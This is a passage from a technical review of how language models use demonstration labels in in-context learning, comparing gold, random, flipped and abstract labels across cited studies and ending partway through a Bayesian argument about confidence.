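*A Systematic Comparison of In-Context Learning Strategies for Peptide Property Prediction* (2026) finds that flipping the labels in a prompt can hurt performance more than removing the examples. The models predicted properties of peptides, short chains of amino acids. Removing the labelled examples lowered macro-F1 (scored from 0 to 1) by between 0.030 and 0.492, while flipping their labels lowered it by between 0.169 and 0.693. The paper treats comparing these two drops as the more informative test of whether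 a model uses the labels. If a model used only the inputs and layout, it should still do better with flipped labels than with no examples.

Flipping labels can lower accuracy by twice as much as randomizing them, so a loss from flipped labels is not the same as a gold-random gap. On a balanced two-class task, a model that learned perfectly from its prompt and had no prior knowledge would score 100% with gold labels, 50% with random ones and 0% with flipped ones.

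Even one wrong label can matter when the model has to infer the rule from the prompt. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* tested models on tasks that included working out which arithmetic operation an unknown symbol stood for. Corrupting one demonstration in prompts of up to eight lowered scores by 16 points on average and by as much as 58. When the corruption changed Qwen3-4B's answer from correct to wrong, the new answer followed the corrupted rule in 81% of cases. The loss also depended on the corrupted demonstration's position, so two prompts with the same number of wrong labels can give quite different scores.

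*MIR-Bench* (2025) reports much more resistance to errors in a different set of rule-learning tasks with 64 examples. Accuracy fell only slightly when fewer than one in eight examples were wrong, and stayed reasonable even when three quarters were. With three quarters wrong, 16 correct examples remain, which is twice the total number of examples in the conflict study's longest prompts. The tasks and models differ too, but the contrast is a reason to report the number of correct labels as well as the percentage.

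### A slope instead of a gap

Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, used partly correct labels to challenge Min and colleagues' conclusion. They tested GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX on 17 classification datasets, with 16 demonstrations and five random seeds. They then fitted a straight line to the scores:

y = β₀ + β₁s

Here s is the percentage of correct labels and y is accuracy. The slope β₁, which they call sensitivity, is how many points of accuracy are lost for each percentage point of labels made wrong. In their own setup the overall slope was 0.309, so going from all labels correct to half correct would lower accuracy by about 15 points, compared with the 2.6-point average loss in classification that Min and colleagues reported.

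One of their objections was that an overall mean hides how much the slopes vary between datasets, from slightly below zero to 0.815 on a hate-speech dataset. Slopes below 0.1 mostly came from datasets on which the models classified poorly even with gold labels.

The studies also differed in their settings. Yoo and colleagues used direct scoring and accuracy for their main analysis, and found that channel scoring lowered the slope. They also included two datasets that Min and colleagues had not used: SST-2, sentences from film reviews, and TREC, questions classified by the type of answer they call for. GPT-J's accuracy fell sharply on both. Part of the disagreement therefore comes from differences in datasets and scoring, and neither study's average is the true size of the effect.

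A straight line can also misdescribe a single dataset. On financial_phrasebank, GPT-J scored 18% with no correct labels, 24% with half correct, 56% with three quarters correct and 71% with all correct. Most of the rise came after the correct labels became a majority. A straight line from 18% to 71% would predict 36% with a third of the labels correct, which is the expected share when labels are drawn uniformly from three classes. The measured score with uniform draws was 20%. Min and colleagues pointed out that an earlier version of the paper had estimated random-label performance by interpolating this way.

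### How much of the slope comes from class imbalance?

Yoo and colleagues published scores for both uniform and shuffled labels, which makes it possible to see where changing label frequencies did the damage. These are GPT-J's accuracies on five of their datasets, in percent:

| Dataset | Zero-shot | Gold | Uniform draws | Shuffled | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 75.5 | 90.3 | 53.6 | 64.0 | 49.4 |
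| TREC | 21.6 | 49.2 | 28.1 | 30.4 | 17.9 |
| financial_phrasebank | 29.6 | 71.0 | 20.2 | 44.8 | 18.3 |
| ethos-race | 32.2 | 78.2 | 55.2 | 78.2 | 22.1 |
| hate_speech18 | 89.5 | 80.5 | 64.0 | 87.7 | 14.0 |

On TREC, shuffling the labels hurt performance almost as much as drawing them uniformly, even though shuffling kept the label frequencies, so the likely cause is the broken mapping between inputs and labels. On financial_phrasebank, shuffling hurt performance about half as much as uniform draws. The reason for this smaller drop is ambiguous, as it is with frequency matching, because shuffling an unbalanced prompt keeps the label frequencies and also leaves more labels correct.

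The two hate-speech datasets are different. On ethos-race, uniform labels lowered the score by 23 points, while shuffled labels did not lower it. GPT-J's gold-label accuracy was 78.2% with every seed, and its macro-F1 was 43.9. A program that always gave the more common answer would get exactly those scores. With always-wrong labels, accuracy fell to 22.1%, close to the share of the rarer class. The model apparently went from giving one answer almost every time to giving the other. The fitted line for this dataset has a slope of about 0.54, even though there is no sign that the model learned to tell the classes apart.

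On hate_speech18, shuffled labels scored higher than gold labels, and the zero-shot prompt scored higher than both. The zero-shot prompt's accuracy and macro-F1 match those of always predicting the most common label. On such a dataset, a large gap between gold labels and labels drawn uniformly at random is poor evidence that the model used the mapping from inputs to labels.

Yoo and colleagues suspected that class imbalance inflated their slopes, and tested this by balancing the demonstrations for several unbalanced datasets, including hate_speech18 and three from the ethos collection. In a balanced two-class prompt, making labels wrong at random leaves the label frequencies roughly even. With balanced demonstrations, the average slope was 0.189 for GPT-NeoX and 0.308 for GPT-J, compared with about 0.63 and 0.58 for lines fitted to the paper's original scores on those four datasets. Changes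 in label frequency therefore seem to account for roughly half of the sensitivity in GPT-J and more than two thirds in GPT-NeoX.

The remaining slopes and the results on TREC and SST-2 support the paper's main claim that correct labels matter. But its most dramatic figures come from hate-speech data, where class imbalance accounts for much of the effect.

### Prompts in which every label is the same

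A constant label is the extreme case of changed label frequencies. Min and colleagues tried putting the word "answer", which was not a valid label, after every input. This did consistently worse than using random English words as labels. As with the repeated test input, they suspected that the model treated the repeated word as a separator.

In a 2026 study of in-context fixation, Liu gave all eight demonstrations the same valid label and tested six base models with up to 8 billion parameters. When the models had to decide whether a description fit a dog or a cat, their accuracy on the class whose label was missing from the prompt was 0 to 12%, compared with 51 to 86% for the control.

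The control that the study calls "shuffled" used correct labels, with both classes equally represented and the demonstrations in random order. The experiment therefore shows what happens when one label dominates the prompt, not how two ways of randomising labels compare. Descriptions of the other animal were trivially easy under the same conditions, because the model kept giving the label it had seen. Accuracy over both classes would be near 50%, which looks like guessing in an ordinary results table.

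Accuracy can change abruptly. Qwen3-8B still identified 42% of the dogs when seven of the eight labels were "cat", but none when all eight were. A single corrective demonstration in the last position raised accuracy from 0 to 100%, while the same demonstration in the first position had no effect. Pythia-1B's accuracy stayed at 0% even with 16 demonstrations instead of eight.

A random-label prompt is more likely to contain only one label when it has few demonstrations. If labels are drawn uniformly from two options, this happens in one prompt in eight with four demonstrations, one in 128 with eight, and almost never with sixteen. Suppose a model ignores the input-label mapping and scores 90% when both labels appear but 50% when only one does. With four demonstrations, it would average 85% under uniform random labels. If the gold-label prompts always contained both labels, the model would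 score 5 points higher with gold labels than with random ones, even though it ignores the mapping. Single-label prompts may have contributed to the unusual 4.4-point gap that Min and colleagues found with four demonstrations and attributed to high variance, although Liu's results do not show how strong the effect is under channel scoring.

Forced balance prevents this if the order is also random. In Liu's tests, Pythia models with a billion or more parameters were 72 to 81 points less accurate when the two labels strictly alternated than when their order was shuffled.

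### How many draws to average, and what to report

For a two-class task, the cleanest comparison uses equal numbers of demonstrations from each class and gives a randomly chosen half of each class the wrong label. With eight positive and eight negative reviews, four of each would change labels. Exactly half the labels stay correct, each label appears as often as in the gold-label prompt, and the labels contain no information about the mapping from inputs to labels. The same method works for four classes and 16 demonstrations if each class's four examples receive four different labels. When this is impractical, shuffling the labels of balanced demonstrations approximates it.

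This design doesn't fix which examples get the wrong labels, so one draw is not enough. If scores vary between draws with a standard deviation of σ, the average of n draws has a standard error of σ/√n. With a standard deviation of 10 points, it takes 25 draws to get a standard error of 2 points. Five draws give a standard error of about 4.5 points, which is larger than many of the disputed gaps.

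Yoo and colleagues' results on SST-2, a film-review dataset, show how unstable an average over five draws can be. SST-2 is nearly balanced, so uniform labels, shuffled labels and exactly 50% correct labels should give similar average scores, but GPT-NeoX scored 85%, 84% and 71% respectively. GPT-J's shuffled-label score had a spread of 18 points across the five seeds. If that spread is a standard deviation, reaching a standard error of 2 points would take 81 draws.

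Five draws per dataset can be enough for an average over many datasets, because much of the noise cancels out, but they are usually too few for claims about a single dataset. For those, twenty to thirty draws are a sensible start, with more if the scores vary widely. *SafeLLM4SE* (2026), a guide to evaluating language models in software engineering, recommends repeating runs until the estimate reaches a precision chosen in advance or the budget runs out. The same rule suits label draws. Stopping as soon as a gap looks significant would bias the result.

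Gold and random labels should go on the same demonstrations in the same order, so that researchers can calculate the performance gap for each pair of prompts and average the gaps. Drawing random labels several times for each set of demonstrations would also separate the effect of the labels from that of the examples, which can be large. When Reif and Schwartz tried five sets of eight demonstrations on each task, Llama-2 7B's average F1 was 0.565 with the best set for each task and 0.355 with the worst.

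Testing more queries doesn't remove the variation between random label assignments. Mishra and colleagues faced a similar problem when they reassigned written category definitions among labels, using ten independent rearrangements on 1,000 documents per dataset. On the political-violence reports, Mistral-7B followed the reassigned definitions 12.9% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 6.5 points between rearrangements. Sampling 1,000 documents would by itself produce an error of only about 1 point. When they compared models before and after further training, they calculated confidence intervals by resampling the rearrangements and then the documents within each one, so the intervals included both sources of uncertainty.

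A report of a random-label experiment should include the drawing rule, the number of draws, and the average and range of the number of correct labels. It should also give the label frequencies in the correct-label and random-label prompts, and the number of prompts in which at least one possible label never appeared. Reporting each dataset's results and their spread would have made much of the dispute over averages easier to settle.

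The report should also give the frequency of each predicted answer and the accuracy for each class. On ethos-race, these would have shown the switch from one answer to the other. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) adds centred accuracy, which subtracts each answer's average score over all test items before choosing the highest-scoring one. This removes a constant preference for one answer. If accuracy recovers after centring, the model could still tell the classes apart and had only shifted towards one label. On an unbalanced test set, centring can also remove part of a justified preference for the common class, so the report should include ordinary accuracy as well.

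## Recognising a task and learning a task

Drawing random labels carefully makes the score cleaner, but it doesn't establish what the score measures. Pan and colleagues divided in-context learning into two abilities. In task recognition, the model identifies a familiar task from the demonstrations and answers from what it learned about that task in pretraining. In task learning, it learns an input-label mapping from the demonstrations. Pan and colleagues measured recognition with random labels and learning with abstract labels, which are meaningless symbols that stand consistently for the classes.

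### What a model that only recognises can use

Such a model can draw on the reviews in the prompt and on the labels in the prompt, but it makes no use of which label goes with which review. With x for the query, Pan and colleagues' condition is

P(y | x, (x₁, y₁), …, (xₖ, yₖ)) = P(y | x, {x₁, …, xₖ}, {y₁, …, yₖ})

If a model only recognises the task, its prediction depends on the inputs and labels in the prompt but not on how they are paired. Swapping the labels of "Subpar acting." and "Beautiful film." changes two pairs but leaves the same four reviews, two Positives and two Negatives, so the probability of "Positive" after "Amazing." stays exactly the same. This is essentially the null hypothesis that Kossen and colleagues test.

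The condition applies most directly to shuffled labels, because drawing labels uniformly at random can turn two Positives and two Negatives into four Positives, which may well change the predictions of a model that only recognises tasks. The condition also treats the demonstrations as unordered, but real models' predictions often depend on their order. A fair test therefore averages the results for each pairing over many orders before comparing pairings.

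### The film reviews with four kinds of labels

The table gives each demonstration's label in four versions of the running example. The last two rows give the answer to "Amazing." that each ability would produce alone.

| | Gold | Random | Flipped | Abstract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subpar acting. | Negative | Positive | Positive | foo |
| Beautiful film. | Positive | Positive | Negative | bar |
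| The plot goes nowhere. | Negative | Negative | Positive | foo |
| I would happily watch it again. | Positive | Negative | Negative | bar |
| Answer from recognition alone | Positive | Positive | Positive | a guess |
| Answer from the prompt's mapping | Positive | no rule to learn | Negative | bar |

Recognising a task and learning it lead to the same answer when the labels are gold, and random labels contain no mapping to learn, so only flipped and abstract labels show whether a model can learn one. Prompts with abstract labels should also omit the word "Sentiment:", since it reveals the task. Pan and colleagues replaced it with a neutral template such as "Label:".

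Abstract labels work as a test because a model that ignores the pairs can't do better than guessing. Suppose the researcher tosses a coin for each prompt to decide whether "foo" stands for the bad reviews or the good ones. Either way, the prompt contains the same four reviews and the same labels, two foos and two bars. A model that satisfies the recognition condition gives "Amazing." the same answer in both cases and is right in only one, so its expected accuracy is 50%, however much it knows about film reviews. The argument requires balanced demonstrations. If three of the four reviews were good, the model could match the more common label to the more common class without using any pairs.

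Flipped labels are a harder test, because the model has to learn the mapping and also follow it against the ordinary meaning of the words. A model that follows a flipped prompt perfectly scores near 0% if researchers keep the gold labels as the answer key, and near 100% if they flip the key too. A score around 50% is ambiguous with either key, because the model may have lost track of the task, or it may be following the prompt on half of the queries and its prior knowledge on the rest.

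### Why random labels don't isolate recognition

A random-label score equals the recognition score only if the model can still identify the task when the pairs are wrong, and only if the wrong pairs don't mislead it. Both assumptions can fail. For example, "Subpar acting" followed by "Positive" is weak evidence that the task isn't sentiment. A model that is good at learning from pairs can also fit a spurious rule to random ones and score lower than it would by recognition alone.

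*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* gives an extreme example. Besides 16 classification datasets, it covers 17 tasks that mostly call for a recalled fact or a simple change to a word, such as naming a country's capital, translating a word into French or giving its antonym. On these tasks, Qwen2.5-1.5B had a macro-F1 of 68.0 with 16 correct demonstrations. Shuffling the answers cut that to 7.5, below the 24.8 it reached with no demonstrations. When half of the answers were correct, it scored 60.7, so the model clearly had most of the knowledge it needed, and the shuffled score is a poor measure of that knowledge. The shuffled score also fell as demonstrations were added, from 16.9 with four to 7.5 with 16. Six of the seven models did worse with 16 shuffled demonstrations than with none.

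The gold-random gap also does not measure how much a model can learn, since the gap may be small only because the model already scores well by recognising the task. Suppose a model classifies 90% of film reviews correctly this way. Even if it could learn any mapping perfectly from four examples, gold labels could add at most 10 points to its score.

### Scores by model size and number of examples

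Pan and colleagues ran their comparison in 2023 on 16 classification datasets covering sentiment, hate speech, topic and stance, and the relation between two sentences. They used three families of base models, all now old: GPT-3 (four versions, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters), LLaMA (7 to 65 billion) and OPT (350 million to 66 billion). Each test example had its own set of up to 32 demonstrations, and the researchers averaged the results over three templates. In the abstract condition, the labels were numbers, letters or symbols. The researchers drew a new assignment of labels to classes for each prompt because models already associate some labels with a class ("0" with negative, for example).

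With random labels, average accuracy was about the same regardless of model size or number of demonstrations. With only eight demonstrations, the smallest GPT-3 model was already about 10 points above the guessing baseline, and the smallest OPT model was about 5 points above it.

Small models did worse with abstract labels than with random labels, and extra demonstrations hardly helped. Large models improved steeply as demonstrations were added. With 32 demonstrations, the largest models scored well above their random-label results, and the largest GPT-3 and OPT models needed only 16 to match their gold-label scores. LLaMA-65B improved similarly but stayed below its gold-label score. Scores rose more slowly for natural language inference than for sentiment, as one would expect if harder distinctions take more examples to learn.

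Gold-label scores also tended to rise with model size, while random-label scores did not, so the gap between them widened. Pan and colleagues used this to explain the small gaps that Min and colleagues had found a year earlier, mostly in smaller models.

They concluded that recognition is available to small models and doesn't improve much with size, while learning emerges in large ones. The claim about learning has direct support, but the claim about recognition relies on treating the random-label score as a measure of recognition. That score could also stay flat because larger models recognise tasks better but lose more accuracy from misleading pairs, so the two effects cancel. Only a condition without misleading pairs could distinguish these explanations.

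The abstract scores also need some caution because several of the datasets, including ethos-race, are unbalanced. On these datasets, a model that merely repeats the most common symbol in its prompt would beat uniform guessing, and would do so more reliably as the prompt grew. This may explain part of the rise in scores with more demonstrations, but it is unlikely to explain why the largest models match their gold-label scores across all 16 datasets.

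### Flipped and unrelated labels

Wei, Wei and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion about model size in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*. They tested GPT-3, OpenAI's InstructGPT and Codex models, and Google's PaLM and Flan-PaLM on up to seven datasets, using 16 demonstrations per class in each prompt and 100 test examples per dataset. They also flipped a growing share of the demonstration labels and scored the models' answers against the gold labels.

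The accuracy of InstructGPT's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with no labels flipped to 22.5% with all of them flipped. It would have scored 9.7% if it had followed the flipped labels as faithfully as the correct ones. The accuracy of small models stayed fairly flat and seldom dropped below chance. Random labels are the midpoint of this experiment, with half the labels flipped. A researcher who stopped there would have missed that text-davinci-002 gave the opposite of its usual answers when more labels were flipped.

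Wei and colleagues say the ability to follow flipped labels emerges with scale, but the evidence that scale is the cause is mixed. The accuracy of the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, fell only to chance, and the researchers counted it as a "small" model because it behaved like one, which makes the claim partly circular. The sizes of the InstructGPT and Codex models were not public. PaLM offers the clearest comparison because its three versions differ only in size, and its accuracy with fully flipped labels fell as low as 31%.

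The results also depended on the dataset. When the task was to tell subjective sentences from objective ones, even small models followed flipped labels. Wei and colleagues had no explanation for this. One possibility is that the models had only a weak idea of which sentences count as "subjective", so the flipped labels conflicted with little prior knowledge. If so, the flipped-label test measures the strength of the prompt's evidence relative to prior knowledge, and a model that fails it may still be able to learn from the prompt.

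The comparison with unrelated labels supports this. Wei and colleagues replaced the label names with "foo" and "bar" and found that large models lost little accuracy, while small ones lost a lot. On a textual entailment task, PaLM stayed near chance with 8 and 62 billion parameters and rose well above it with 540 billion. Models almost always learned unrelated labels better than flipped ones, and the difference was greatest for mid-sized models. On film reviews, text-curie-001 scored 94% with "foo" and "bar", but its accuracy in following the prompt was 74 points lower when "positive" and "negative" were swapped. It could evidently learn a mapping from these demonstrations but couldn't apply one that contradicted the meanings of the label words.

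Instruction tuning, which trains a pretrained model further on tasks phrased as instructions, made models better at learning unrelated labels but worse at following flipped ones. With unrelated labels, the instruction-tuned Flan-PaLM-8B beat PaLM-8B by 9.6 points and nearly matched PaLM-62B. With flipped labels, no Flan-PaLM model's accuracy fell below random guessing, even when every label was wrong. Wei and colleagues concluded that instruction tuning improves the learning of mappings but strengthens reliance on the meaning of labels even more. This can't hold for every kind of instruction tuning, because text-davinci-002 was also instruction-tuned and followed flipped labels better than PaLM did.

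More recent tests on small models give similar results to older ones. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* reports that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified 90.4% of film-review sentences correctly with no demonstrations and 47.4% with eight flipped ones. The paper concludes that models of up to 12 billion weights can't flip their labels. On sentiment tasks, a single flipped demonstration lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 points and eight lowered it by more than 40, so accuracy was still falling when the experiment stopped at eight, a quarter of the number Wei and colleagues had used. The result shows that eight demonstrations are too few for this model, but leaves open what 32 or 200 would do.

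*Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) found the same weakness on a task where the model decides whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point. When the researchers swapped "Yes" and "No", prompting alone did badly, and fine-tuning on swapped examples did much better.

### How strongly prior knowledge pulls predictions

Flipped labels are artificial, and the usual conflict in practice is milder. A dataset's annotators may have drawn the line between two categories differently from the model. Chochlakis, Potamianos and colleagues (2024) measured this in *The Strong Pull of Prior Knowledge in Large Language Models* for emotion recognition, where a tweet or Reddit comment can have several labels at once, such as anger and disgust.

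One study of emotion recognition used a model's predictions under random-label prompts as a stand-in for its prior knowledge. Each demonstration paired a real text with the set of emotions from another text, which preserved the tendency of certain emotions to occur together. The study then compared the model's predictions under gold-label demonstrations with both the gold labels and its random-label predictions. If they were closer to the random-label predictions, prior knowledge had influenced the model more than the demonstrations had.

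It usually did, and the pull was stronger in larger models. GPT-3.5 did about as well with random labels as with gold ones. When the researchers took the predictions it had made from random-label prompts, used them as the labels in its prompts, and scored it against them, its score almost doubled. So the model could reproduce a complicated labelling scheme from demonstrations if it already tended to follow that scheme. A much smaller model trained directly on the emotion data beat all the language models, by more than 50% on the Reddit comments. This shows that the human labels followed a pattern that a model could learn.

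The difference in tasks may explain why this seems to contradict the finding that larger models learn more from the prompt. A model can learn two symbols for good and bad reviews from a handful of examples, but it may need hundreds to learn how a group of annotators tends to label 11 emotions, and the main experiments stopped at 25. The larger models included GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B, both tuned for chat, and Chochlakis and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't control for that training. Some of the apparent effect of size may therefore come from tuning, as it did in Flan-PaLM.

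Random-label predictions also varied from run to run about as much as ordinary few-shot predictions did, even when the researchers kept the texts fixed and redrew only the labels. If these predictions reflected only prior knowledge, redrawing the labels should have made little difference.

### Attention heads for the two abilities

All the experiments described so far infer the two abilities from scores. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, looked for them inside the model. A transformer contains many attention heads, each of which gathers information from earlier tokens and adds a vector to the model's running representation of the text. To predict the next token, the model compares the final representation with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary.

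Write a for a head's output, w_y for the stored vector of label y, and y* for the correct label. The label vectors together span a small region, or subspace, of the model's representation space. Yang and colleagues gave each head two scores:

recognition score = length of the projection of a onto the subspace of the label vectors

learning score = average of a · (w_y* − w_y′) over the wrong labels y′, divided by the recognition score

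Heads with high recognition scores push the prediction towards the set of valid labels, while those with high learning scores push it towards the right label and away from the others.

They then disabled the top 3% of each kind of head and tested the effect with eight demonstrations on seven datasets. The main results are for Llama-3-8B. Without the recognition heads, the share of answers that were valid labels fell from nearly 100% to about 20%, and accuracy collapsed too. Without the learning heads, accuracy fell by about 30% but the share of valid answers fell by only about 10%, so the model mostly still answered "positive" or "negative" but often chose the wrong one. The recognition heads overlapped heavily with induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. Unlike the learning heads, the recognition heads varied little between datasets.

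These results show that identifying the set of labels and choosing among them depend on partly separate mechanisms. Yang and colleagues call the first recognition and the second learning, so picking Positive over Negative counts as learning even if the model could do so from prior knowledge alone. Pan and colleagues instead count both steps as recognition when a model identifies the task as sentiment classification and then uses prior knowledge to label "Amazing." as Positive. The learning heads that Yang and colleagues identify attend mostly to the query rather than to the demonstration labels, which would be equally consistent with a mechanism for applying prior knowledge.

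Two further experiments strengthen the evidence connecting the learning heads to the demonstrations. When the researchers scrambled the letters of the demonstration texts, which left no mapping to learn, disabling the learning heads made almost no difference. When they replaced the labels with arbitrary tokens such as "0" and "1", disabling the learning heads still hurt accuracy, while disabling the heads tied to the original label words did little. The learning heads therefore seem to help when the right answer depends on the pairs in the prompt. Flipped labels would be a sharper test, because prior knowledge and the prompt's mapping would then favour different heads.

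### Models that gained nothing from gold labels and still learned

*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* tested flipped labels on state-space models, which replace attention with a running summary of the text, and on hybrids that combine the two. On the 16 classification datasets, the paper mapped every label one-to-one onto a wrong one, in both the demonstrations and the answer key. The table gives average macro-F1 for two transformers, a hybrid (Zamba2) and a state-space model (Mamba2). The few-shot columns use 16 demonstrations.

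| Model | No demonstrations | Gold | Shuffled | Flipped key, no demonstrations | Flipped key, flipped demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 33.8 | 48.6 | 38.3 | 37.7 | 40.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 27.7 | 38.1 | 30.8 | 38.5 | 44.4 |
| Zamba2-1.2B | 34.5 | 35.0 | 30.1 | 34.4 | 40.9 |
| Mamba2-1.3B | 34.1 | 34.5 | 29.0 | 35.8 | 40.3 |

Demonstrations with gold labels raised Zamba2's score by 0.5 points and Mamba2's by 0.4 compared with no demonstrations. The input-label pairs were still affecting the models' answers, because shuffling the labels lowered both scores by about 5 points, to below zero-shot. Flipped demonstrations raised the scores by 6.5 and 4.5 points on a mapping the models were unlikely to have seen in training. Comparing only gold labels with no demonstrations would miss this evidence that the models can learn from a prompt.

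The gold-random gap also poorly predicted how well a model learned the flipped mapping. Qwen2.5 had the largest gap of all seven models, at 10.3 points, and gained the least from flipped demonstrations, at 3.1. Zamba2 had the smallest gap and gained twice as much as Qwen2.5. One explanation is that Qwen2.5 had more prior knowledge of these tasks, which helps with gold labels and interferes with flipped ones. With 32 demonstrations, its gain rose to 7.1 points, close to that of the other models, which is consistent with Qwen2.5 needing more evidence to overcome that knowledge.

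Six of the seven models scored higher on the flipped mapping than on the correct one, and most of them agreed with the flipped key at least as well as with the gold key before seeing any demonstrations. Prior knowledge can't explain that, so the relabelling may have made the flipped version easier to score well on. The improvement with more demonstrations is therefore safer evidence of learning than the scores themselves. Because the models were so weak on these datasets to begin with, the experiment also shows learning where there was little prior knowledge to override. That makes it closer to an abstract-label test than to Wei and colleagues' test with flipped film reviews.

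Even so, these models have only 1 to 1.5 billion weights. Pan and colleagues' finding that small models can't learn mappings applied to the small models of 2023 but no longer holds as a general rule about size.

### Is learning a mapping only a subtler kind of recognition?

Pan and colleagues conceded that success with abstract labels could itself count as "an advanced form of 'task recognition'", because the model may be matching the pattern in the prompt to something it learned in pretraining. To label "Amazing." as "bar", for example, a model can use its existing knowledge to judge that the review is favourable, then find a favourable review in the prompt and copy its label. This requires no new knowledge of sentiment, and pretraining constantly rewards looking things up in earlier text.

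*What Do Language Models Learn in Context?* (2024) separates three hypotheses about in-context learning. The model may select a task from pretraining, it may be able to learn tasks that were not in pretraining, or it may combine pretraining tasks into new ones. Labelling film reviews "foo" and "bar" fits the third hypothesis, because the model could classify the sentiment and then replace the label names.

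Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?*, built a small-scale version of the abstract-label test to see where the ability comes from. They trained GPT-2 models from scratch on sequences of labelled number vectors. A linear rule sorted the vectors into groups, and each group's label was an arbitrary token, like "foo" for bad reviews. Only the model trained on the widest range of label tokens could handle tokens it had never seen as labels. When the researchers changed the underlying rule from linear to quadratic, that model failed too, even though the right label was in the prompt. It could apply new labels to a familiar type of rule but could not learn a new type of rule from the prompt.

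They also tested Llama-3-8B on a rule it couldn't have seen before. The inputs were random words, and a random linear function of the model's word vectors assigned each word to one of ten label words. Accuracy was close to the 10% expected from guessing. It was far higher when the model only had to remember ten word pairs repeated in the prompt. The rule was demanding because Llama-3-8B represents each word with 4,096 numbers, and a few hundred examples are far too few to determine a linear rule on that many numbers. Wang and colleagues point out that a GPT-2 trained on the task solved it, but training on a thousand variants of a rule makes the next one much easier for a model to learn.

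One of Wei and colleagues' results fits the objection. When they replaced the words in the demonstration inputs with random words, even the largest models did no better than guessing on almost every dataset with "foo" and "bar" labels. Success with abstract labels depends on understanding the inputs, and that understanding comes from pretraining.

The objection is right about what abstract labels leave untested, but the distinction still holds. Pan and colleagues' condition concerns the use of pairs, not novelty. A model that ignores the pairs gets 50% on balanced, randomly assigned abstract labels, so a model that gets 90% is using them, whether by copying from a similar example or in some more elaborate way. That ability is already useful to a company that wants complaints sorted into its own categories. Calling it recognition would make the word cover both a model that responds to the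 labels in its prompt and one that doesn't.

Some evidence also suggests that models can learn more than a change of names. Wei and colleagues gave models lists of 16 whole numbers, labelled by whether a hidden weighted sum exceeded a threshold, with 16 examples on each side of the threshold. The largest Codex model beat guessing by 19 points, well outside the error expected from 100 test cases, though a standard classification algorithm did better. The model could not have answered from stored facts about such numbers. Wang and colleagues' own GPT-2 experiments can also support the reply. A model trained on linear functions treated every new problem as linear, but it still estimated each problem's new coefficients from the examples in the prompt.

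Training that seems to reward only recognition can still produce a general method, at least for a while. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) studied simple regression models trained on a fixed set of tasks, where the best way to meet the training objective is to assume that every new prompt comes from that set. The models first learned the average of the training tasks, then could temporarily handle tasks outside the set, and only later memorised the training tasks. These are toy models, and the unseen tasks were linear, like the training tasks.

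Novelty is therefore better treated as a matter of degree. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) recommends asking how a model's ability to learn a new task depends on that task's relation to the ones it trained on. Labelling bad reviews "Foo" is close to pretraining, sorting complaints into a company's categories is somewhat further away, and learning a random function of word vectors is about as far as a task can get. Random labels can't show how far along this scale a model can learn, because they contain no mapping to learn.

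## Why equal accuracy does not show that labels are ignored

Suppose a model classifies film reviews with 90% accuracy whether the examples in its prompt have gold labels or random ones. It may have ignored the labels, or it may have used all of them, with the wrong random labels cancelling the right ones so that its prior knowledge determined its answers. Accuracy can't distinguish these explanations because it depends only on which label the model ranks highest for each review.

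Some researchers still treat equal scores as proof that the model ignores the labels. *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (2026) shuffles the labels of example images and, where the score stays about the same, concludes that "the model is ignoring demonstration content and riding its priors". *When Demonstrations Fail* draws a similar conclusion about audio models, based partly on tests with shuffled labels.

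### Contradictory labels that cancel

Bayes' rule shows how a model could use every label and still give the same answer. Suppose a model assigns probabilities to two mappings for the film-review prompt. The usual mapping labels good reviews "Positive" and bad ones "Negative", and the reversed mapping swaps these labels. For illustration, assume that before any demonstrations the prior odds are 20 to 1 in favour of the usual mapping, and that 20% of the labels contradict the true mapping.

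A label that agrees with the usual mapping has a probability of 0.8 under that mapping and 0.2 under the reversed one, so it multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4. A label that disagrees divides them by 4. After a agreeing labels and d disagreeing ones,

odds = 20 × 4^(a − d)

With 16 demonstrations, this gives:

| Labels that agree | Labels that disagree | Odds | Answer to "Amazing." |
|---|---|---|---|
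| 16 | 0 | 86 billion to 1 for the usual mapping | Positive |
| 12 | 4 | 1.3 million to 1 for the usual mapping | Positive |
| 8 | 8 | 20 to 1 for the usual mapping | Positive |
| 6 | 10 | 13 to 1 for the reversed mapping | Negative |
| 0 | 16 | 215 million to 1 for the reversed mapping | Negative |

With eight correct and eight wrong labels, the odds end where they began and the answer is the same as with gold labels. The model has still used all 16 labels. Correcting one wrong label would have raised the odds to 320 to 1.

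But coin flips don't always produce eight of each. Six or fewer labels are correct in about 23% of prompts, and there this model would answer "Negative". Its accuracy would fall from 100% to 77%, a far larger drop than Min and colleagues found in 2022.

Real models probably give each extra label less weight than the one before. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) models in-context learning as Bayesian updating in which the logarithm of the evidence from N examples grows with N^(1−α) rather than with N. If α were 0.5, 16 labels would count for as much as four do in the simple version. The answer would then reverse only when three or fewer of the 16 labels were correct, which happens in about 1% of prompts.

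So a model of this kind would lose about one point of accuracy with random labels, well within the range of the 2022 results, even though every label affected its odds. Sixteen wrong labels would still reverse its answer, at odds of 13 to 1. That prediction doesn't fit the 2022 models, which kept most of their gains when every label was wrong. They may have had much stronger prior odds or made little use of the labels. The calculation shows only that equal accuracy isn't enough to tell whether a model uses the labels.

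### Confidence can fall while accuracy holds

With only two possible mappings, confidence also barely changes. The probability of "Positive" for "Amazing." is 0.80 after 16 gold labels and 0.77 after eight correct and eight incorrect labels. But a sensible reader of a contradictory prompt would also suspect that the labels follow no rule. Suppose the model includes this possibility, under which each label has a probability of 0.5, and assigns prior weights of 20 to the usual mapping, 1 to the reversed mapping and 1 to no rule.

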